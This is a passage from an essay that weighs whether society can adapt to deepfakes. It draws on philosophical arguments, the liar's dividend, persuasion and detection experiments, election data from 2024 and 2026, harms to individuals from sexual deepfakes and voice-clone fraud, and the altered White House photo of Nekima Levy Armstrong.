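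All of this depends on the generator marking its output, and anyone who wants to deceive can choose one that doesn't. Platforms would then need software that recognizes AI images from their content alone. The Washington Post calls such tools unreliable, and fakers can train their own systems to evade them. Chatbots are a poor substitute, as when Grok labeled one Sora clip real on the grounds that it came from "Sora News", a program that doesn't exist.

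So the reply on scale describes something that platforms could do but mostly don't yet. They are doing more of it, and The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026) reports that TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026. But even if platforms labeled every marked file, they would catch mainly people who weren't trying to hide anything.

### From photographs to video and voice

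Rini bases her case on how recordings affect testimony. People learn about most public events from what others tell them, and recordings help keep those others honest. Sometimes a recording exposes a lie. President Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, until he had to hand over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's investigation. He resigned within weeks. Rini puts greater weight on deterrence, arguing that public figures take more care to tell the truth because they know a tape might exist. She calls this role of recordings an "epistemic backstop".

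She expects public disputes over whether some important tape is real, with experts on both sides and opinion dividing by party. After several of these, she thinks, people will stop treating any recording as decisive, and witnesses will lose a reason to be honest. She fears this more than she fears people believing deepfakes.

Rini also asks why Photoshop didn't have this effect. One of her answers is that moving pictures feel more like reality than stills do, so losing faith in them would be more of a shock. Her most important answer is that people could use video to check photographs. In late 2019, a picture circulated that seemed to show Joe Biden nibbling his wife's finger at a campaign rally. A journalist who suspected it was doctored looked for video, which showed something only slightly less strange. Kevin Kelly had noticed in 2008 that trust was shifting to video. Rini says "We're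 falling down one ledge at a time" in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), and she wasn't sure there was another ledge below video.

This point would be hard to rebut with the adaptation argument, because it is a reason why the method society used to cope with Photoshop might not work again.

Cavedon-Taylor's *Deepfakes* summarizes the philosopher Don Fallis's way of measuring the loss. On his account, a video carries information about an event if the video is more likely to exist when the event happened than when it didn't, and the bigger the difference, the more information it carries. Fallis compares videos to the stripes of the venomous coral snake. If harmless king snakes with similar stripes multiply, the stripes become a less reliable sign of danger, even though the coral snakes have not changed.

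An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 10,000 politicians are accused of bribery and 1,000 of them are guilty. A genuine video surfaces in 20 percent of the guilty cases and a fake in 0.1 percent of the innocent ones, which makes 200 genuine videos and 9 fakes. A viewer who sees one of these videos should be about 96 percent confident that the politician is guilty. If fakes become easy to make and surface in 5 percent of the innocent cases, there are 450 of them, and the viewer should be only 31 percent confident. Now suppose a news outlet checks the videos and publishes 90 percent of the genuine ones but only 2 percent of the fakes. It publishes 180 genuine videos and 9 fakes, so a viewer who sees one there should be about 95 percent confident.

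| Invented situation | Genuine videos | Fakes | Chance of guilt, given a video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes are rare | 200 | 9 | 96% |
| Fakes are common | 200 | 450 | 31% |
| Fakes are common, but an outlet checks | 180 | 9 | 95% |

In Fallis's terms, a video was at first 200 times as likely to surface for a guilty politician as for an innocent one (20 percent against 0.1 percent), and later only 4 times as likely. Defenders of his view can point out that the genuine videos lost most of their evidential value through no fault of the people who filmed them. If no outlet checks a whistleblower's video, viewers should be only 31 percent confident of guilt. The outlet rejected 20 whistleblowers' genuine videos along with 441 fakes, so anyone who knows that it rejected a video should be only about 4 percent confident of guilt.

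The other side can point to the last row, where a competent editor restores nearly all of a video's value as evidence, even if the viewer has no skill at spotting fakes. Habgood-Coote would predict this result. In *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022) reply to Fallis. They accept that deepfakes may produce more false positives, but argue that the resulting threat to knowledge might still be negligible. Even in the second row, a video triples the chance of guilt from an initial 10 percent.

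But the recovery depends heavily on the outlet's skill. If it let through 20 percent of the fakes instead of 2 percent, it would publish 90 of them, and confidence would reach only 67 percent. An editor who can't spot a fake by looking would have to find out who filmed the video and whether anything else supports it. Viewers also have to believe the outlet does this. Tech Policy Press' *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More Than Ever* similarly argues that provenance records are useless to people who distrust whoever certifies them.

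### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" in their article *Deep Fakes* (2019). They argue that as the public learns that AI can fake video and audio convincingly, a guilty person's claim that a genuine recording is fake becomes more believable. The dividend therefore grows "in proportion to success in educating the public about the dangers of deep fakes". This is a problem for Westling's version of the adaptation argument, which holds that growing awareness of fakes protects people.

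A liar can benefit from calling a real video fake even if no fakes exist. In the invented example, suppose only 9 fakes are circulating, but viewers have heard so much about deepfakes that they assume there are 450. They will give each video 31 percent confidence when it deserves 96 percent, which will help the 200 guilty politicians on film.

Groundless suspicion can also do harm when nobody is lying. In late 2018 Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, appeared in a video after a stroke had kept him out of sight for months. Some opponents said a machine had generated it. Rini notes that the video was probably genuine, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup.

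Politicians have since used the excuse. In September 2025 a reporter asked President Donald Trump about a video of someone dropping a bag from an upstairs window of the White House. Trump said it was probably AI, although a White House official had already told reporters that it showed a contractor doing maintenance. He then said that if something really bad happened, he might have to just blame AI. That same week Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, suggested that American footage of a deadly strike on a boat was AI-generated, even though the United States had announced the strike.

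One reply is that people disowned genuine pictures long before AI, and the Venezuelan denial closely resembles the Libyan one of 1989. Another is that such denials often fail. In 2016 a reporter accused Corey Lewandowski, Trump's campaign manager, of grabbing her arm. The campaign answered that none of the more than 100 cameras and reporters present had captured it, but journalists then found two videos that showed it from different angles. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, denied sexually harassing a reporter, who had recorded him on her phone. He said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his, because he heard his own voice only "through my own body". He soon had to resign.

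With the invented figures, a second video would raise confidence from 31 percent to 64, and a third to 88, even when fakes are common, but only if the videos are independent. Rini observes that the Lewandowski footage was persuasive partly because nobody in 2016 could fake matching videos overnight, but a single faker can now make several angles of the same invented scene. Videos from strangers who were all at a rally would still be strong evidence. If one anonymous account posted three clips, the second and third would add little to the first.

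This leaves public events much better protected than private ones. Lewandowski was in a crowd of reporters, but only one phone recorded Fukuda, and bribes also tend to be paid in private. Provenance records may be more useful for defending real recordings of private events than for catching fakes. In an ITmedia article on AI disinformation in Ukraine, Nobuyoshi Kodera (2026) writes that C2PA's purpose is shifting from exposing false footage to proving that real footage is real, and gives Ukraine's public broadcaster as his example. A reporter in the position of Fukuda's accuser could better rebut a claim that her recording was a deepfake if her phone had signed it as she made it.

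## What the evidence shows on the disputed points

### Does realism make a lie more persuasive?

Supporters of the adaptation argument expect deepfakes to persuade people about as well as older kinds of falsehood, while their opponents expect deepfakes to be more persuasive because watching a video feels like seeing the event. The political scientists Barari, Lucas and Munger tested this in fall 2020 on a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans. For the study, *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025), they made their own deepfakes with industry partners and a professional actor.

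Participants scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real stories about that year's Democratic presidential primary. Most feeds also contained an invented scandal about candidate Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text story or a skit by an impersonator. The other feeds contained an ordinary attack ad or nothing extra. *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, from Washington University in St. Louis, reports that the video deceived 42 percent of the people who saw it, the audio 44 percent and the text 42 percent. The video also made people dislike Warren slightly more than the audio and text did, but that difference could be chance, and the video didn't hurt her significantly more than the attack ad did.

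This is good evidence that realism adds little persuasive power, though more than four in ten viewers still believed in a scandal that never happened. The text version also had an advantage over a stranger's bare claim because it appeared among genuine news stories. The experiment didn't test what would happen if Warren denied the story, which is when Rini thinks a recording matters most.

The deepfakes were made with 2020 tools, and today's would look better. But a second task suggests that viewers rely heavily on whether the event itself is plausible. The same people watched eight news clips and tried to pick out the fakes. They correctly identified a deepfake of Donald Trump announcing his resignation before the election 89 percent of the time, but a deepfake of Hillary Clinton making a mild point about her opponent's tax plan only 21 percent of the time. A fake is therefore more likely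 to succeed if it shows something unremarkable, as the Tydings composite did by showing only a senator listening to someone.

### Can people learn to spot fakes?

Westling expects exposure to crude fakes to teach people caution. Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2019), in *Human detection of machine manipulated media*, found some support for this. They built an AI tool that automatically removed an object from a photograph and filled in the background, as Stalin's retouchers did by hand. Visitors to their website saw one altered and one unaltered picture, guessed which was which, and then learned the answer. Between August 2018 and May 2019 the site collected 242,216 guesses. Among people who saw at least ten pairs, accuracy rose from 78 percent on the first pair to 88 percent on the tenth, after little more than a minute of practice. Participants learned fastest when the missing object was a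 person.

On social media, nobody tells people that one of two pictures is fake or gives them the answer afterwards. The tool was also crude by current standards, and people still did worse on its better fakes, reaching 83 percent accuracy by the tenth picture, compared with 94 percent on its poorer ones. If Norder of Meta is right that people can't recognize recent models' output, this kind of practice is now of little use.

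The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and again in October. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most of them could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. They consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories. Chatbots are therefore more useful to voters for checking a claim that voting machines were rigged than for checking whether a picture of the rigging is real.

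### Does denial pay?

If Chesney and Citron are right about the liar's dividend, a politician caught in a real scandal should gain by calling the evidence fake. Daniel Schiff, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Natália Bueno have tested this in several studies. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024) reports that such false denials can raise public support, and that the effect is not confined to one party's supporters. But people found claims that a video was a deepfake less believable than attempts to discredit a written report.

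Denial worked, but less well against video, the kind of evidence that deepfakes threaten. This counts against Rini's fear that people would soon stop treating recordings as decisive. However, the three researchers wrote in May 2024 and said only that denial was "currently" less believable against video. Sora 2 appeared more than a year later, so their result cannot show whether video has kept its advantage since.

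Barari and colleagues' second task shows who might believe a false claim that a real video is fake. Some of the eight clips were real, and party loyalty affected judgments of these more than judgments of the deepfakes. One was leaked footage of Barack Obama hinting to the Russian president at a deal after the election. Half of Republicans but only 20 percent of Democrats believed it was authentic. Democrats were also less likely to believe a real clip of Trump urging caution about COVID-19 (58 percent, against 81 percent of Republicans). The researchers had asked everyone to look for fakes, which probably made participants more suspicious than usual, but repeated public warnings about deepfakes could have a similar effect.

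An earlier experiment used a video that BuzzFeed had made to warn about deepfakes, in which Obama appears to insult Trump. According to Good Authority, people who saw only the deceptive part were no more likely to believe that Obama had said the words than people who saw the whole video, including the part that reveals the trick, but they were much more likely to be unsure. That uncertainty may be enough to protect a guilty politician, since uncertain voters have little reason to abandon him.

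In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Stanford law professor Nate Persily says he worries more about people dismissing real recordings than about people being fooled by fakes. Sarah Kreps of Cornell adds that constant vigilance is tiring, and that people may come to assume everything is fake until proven otherwise.

That outcome isn't inevitable. In the eight-clip task, people with more digital literacy were better at telling real clips from fake ones, so they weren't just doubting everything. Education that improves this ability would reduce the liar's dividend.

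### Have cheap fakes changed elections?

The year 2024 was an early test of predictions that deepfakes would disrupt elections. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, reviews every case that *Wired* magazine collected from that year's elections worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. For example, a California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters.

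For the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what it would have cost to make similar material without AI, by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. The cost was at most a few hundred dollars in each case. Sometimes an ordinary edit was enough, as when someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project found that such "cheap fakes" were used seven times as often as AI-generated ones in the American election.

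Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that the supply of fakes does not limit political misinformation, because people look for claims that fit their views and accept crude evidence for them, and AI does not make distribution cheaper. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) adds another reason why deceptive fakes were scarcer than expected. Influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious because deception carried legal and reputational risks. This restraint is consistent with what Lopes and Habgood-Coote argue.

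By the November 2026 midterms, American campaigns were using AI much more. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports that the project had found 33 political ads made or enhanced with AI by May, with about $20 million spent on showing them, and 164 by early September, with just under $80 million spent. Sixty-nine percent had no disclaimer. After the election, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, put this spending at more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle. That was still less than 2 percent of spending on all campaign advertising, which one tracking firm estimated at over $10 billion in October.

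The best-known of these ads is hard to classify as simply true or false. Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, apparently rewriting the Book of Genesis. Talarico had made remarks like those in the ad, but Axios found that the campaign had changed some of the wording and removed context. Dale Leal notes in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026) that a disclosure appeared 20 seconds in. A viewer who reads it will know that the scene is artificial, but not which words are Talarico's.

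State laws seem to have done little to slow the spread of AI content in political campaigns. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, ran detection software on websites, emails and posts from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025. AI content rose significantly, and campaigns often did not disclose it. Candidates in states that restrict deceptive AI content or require labels did not produce measurably less AI content overall, although federal races showed a modest difference. This is a limited test of the laws, because most cover only "materially deceptive" content, while the software counted all the AI content it could detect, including ordinary campaign text.

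None of these figures shows how anyone voted. A mayoral candidate in Louisiana blamed his defeat partly on a deepfake ad, but no one can test whether he would have won without it. The Senate committee that investigated the Tydings composite could not test its effect on the vote either.

A fake could change the result of an election and still have too small an effect for polls to detect. If it moved one voter in 200 from one candidate to the other, the gap between them would change by one percentage point, enough to reverse a close result. But a poll of 1,000 people can easily be wrong by three points on each candidate's share, so polls before and after the fake would probably not reveal the shift.

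Researchers also see only part of what voters see. A New York University team that tried to collect examples of AI in campaigns wrote for Brookings that social media companies had cut off access to large-scale data on what users see, that the companies' archives of political ads were incomplete, and that few consultants volunteered material. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that *Wired*'s low count could mean either few deepfakes or many missing entries. Any such collection contains only the fakes that somebody noticed, as with the Soviet pictures that King identified.

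The lack of visible damage counts against the more extreme predictions. Cavedon-Taylor (2025), in *Deepfakes and Democracy*, argues that if deepfakes were going to throw elections into chaos, there should be some sign of it by now, since the technology was already good enough to fool people. He suspects the explanation is that politics in many countries already contains so much spin and lying that deepfakes can hardly make it worse, not that society has adapted. If he is right, deepfakes might do more damage in a country whose voters have good reason to trust what they see.

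### Where cheap fakes have done clear harm

Cavedon-Taylor contrasts the lack of damage to elections with the well-documented harm deepfakes have done to individuals, mainly women. In 2024 the BBC reported on a woman it called Jodie, who had found deepfakes of herself online after years of harassment. A close friend from university had made and circulated them, and a court gave him a suspended prison sentence. Earlier that year, pornographic deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread from an anonymous message board to the major social networks.

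The adaptation argument is about belief. Learning to doubt pictures will help the public protect a politician whose career depends on what voters believe, but it won't do much for Jodie. As Cavedon-Taylor points out, viewers of the Swift images were unlikely to think they were real, and the images hurt her anyway by linking her in people's minds with sexual acts. Retouched fashion photographs harmed teenagers who knew about the retouching for a similar reason, but those magazines rarely singled out a schoolgirl or an ex-girlfriend, as almost anyone can with face-swapping tools.

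Fraud depends on belief, but it only has to convince one person. In 2019 criminals telephoned an employee of a British energy company using a clone of his chief executive's voice. The employee knew the chief executive, found the voice convincing and transferred $243,000. Kevin Kelly's advice to trust the source was no help, because the criminals had faked the source. A company can still protect itself by requiring staff to call back on a known number, but every company and family that might get such a call has to adopt that habit.

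The cost of a fake also matters more in fraud than in politics. PolitiFact reports that a New Orleans magician needed 20 minutes and $1 to clone Joe Biden's voice for a January 2024 robocall that told New Hampshire voters to skip the state's primary. Kapoor and Narayanan reasonably say that a human impersonator would have done almost as well, since the call played a single recording to everyone. A fraudster who wants to imitate a thousand different bosses needs a thousand recordings. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds and brings in $243,000, cloned voices at $1 each would make a large profit, while impersonators at $300 each would cost $300,000 and lose money. The success rate is invented, but the example shows how cheaper fakes can make a crime profitable even if they are no more convincing than a good mimic.

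These examples show that both harms happen, though not how common they are. Nobody has shown that deepfakes affected an election result. Kapoor and Narayanan's review doesn't contradict these examples, because it covers only political misinformation. It sets aside four scams in the *Wired* collection as a different problem and lists sexual images made without consent among AI's real dangers. People who cite the review as evidence that deepfakes do little damage in general go beyond what it found.

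Lawmakers have treated sexual deepfakes differently from political ones. Congress never passed the 1912 bill on doctored photographs, but in 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act. Bloomberg Government's *Deepfakes Are Hard to Punish* (2025) explains that the act makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. This should help victims, though 48 hours is long enough for many people to save a copy. The act does not cover other deepfakes. The Federal Communications Commission used older rules about automated calls to fine the man responsible for the Biden robocall $6 million.

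### Who holds the original?

Soviet erasures lasted because the party controlled both the newspapers and the earlier prints. Supporters of the adaptation argument can argue that no democratic government has that power now. An incident in January 2026 largely supports them. Federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest that disrupted a service at a Minnesota church where an immigration enforcement official is a pastor. The homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, posted a photograph of the arrest in which Levy Armstrong looks composed. Later that day the White House posted the same photograph, altered so that she appeared to be sobbing.

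The altered photo of a Minnesota activist that the White House shared was very realistic and carried no label. NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* found that viewers could detect the alteration only by comparing the photo with the earlier version. Software was less reliable than this comparison. When The Intercept (2026) ran the image through Google's detection tool, the tool first indicated that Google's own AI had altered it, but in a later test classified it as authentic.

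Levy Armstrong's husband filmed the arrest for more than seven minutes, and she released the video the next day. *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* (Brook and Raza, 2026) reports that she does not appear to cry at any point in it. The video also shows an agent recording her on a phone and assuring her that the footage will not go on Twitter, because "we don't want to create a false narrative".

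So the public could recognize this fake within a day, while Soviet readers waited decades. This was partly luck, because a member of the same government had posted the unaltered picture first. Without that picture, Levy Armstrong would still have had the video, which was strong evidence but not the same photograph, and officials could have said that she cried after the camera stopped.

Exposure also had little effect on the people responsible. Kaelan Dorr, a White House communications official, answered critics with "The memes will continue." Huamani (2026), in *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’*, quotes David Rand of Cornell, who thought that calling the picture a "meme" was an attempt to pass it off as a joke. Zach Henry, a Republican consultant who generally praised the White House's social media work, said that people who spend all day online would recognize a meme at once,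 while their grandparents might not. Unlike the editors of the *Los Angeles Times* in 2003, the White House apparently did not fear losing its audience's trust, which is a problem for any version of the adaptation argument in which publishers behave well to protect their reputations.

The comparison also depended on having an original. Retouchers start from a real photograph, and even a composite has sources that someone may find, as Senate investigators found the two pictures behind the Tydings fake. An AI generator can produce a scene from a written description. After an immigration officer shot Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis that same month, AI-generated videos circulated of women driving away from immigration officers. No unaltered version of those videos exists, so refuting one means showing that the event never took place.
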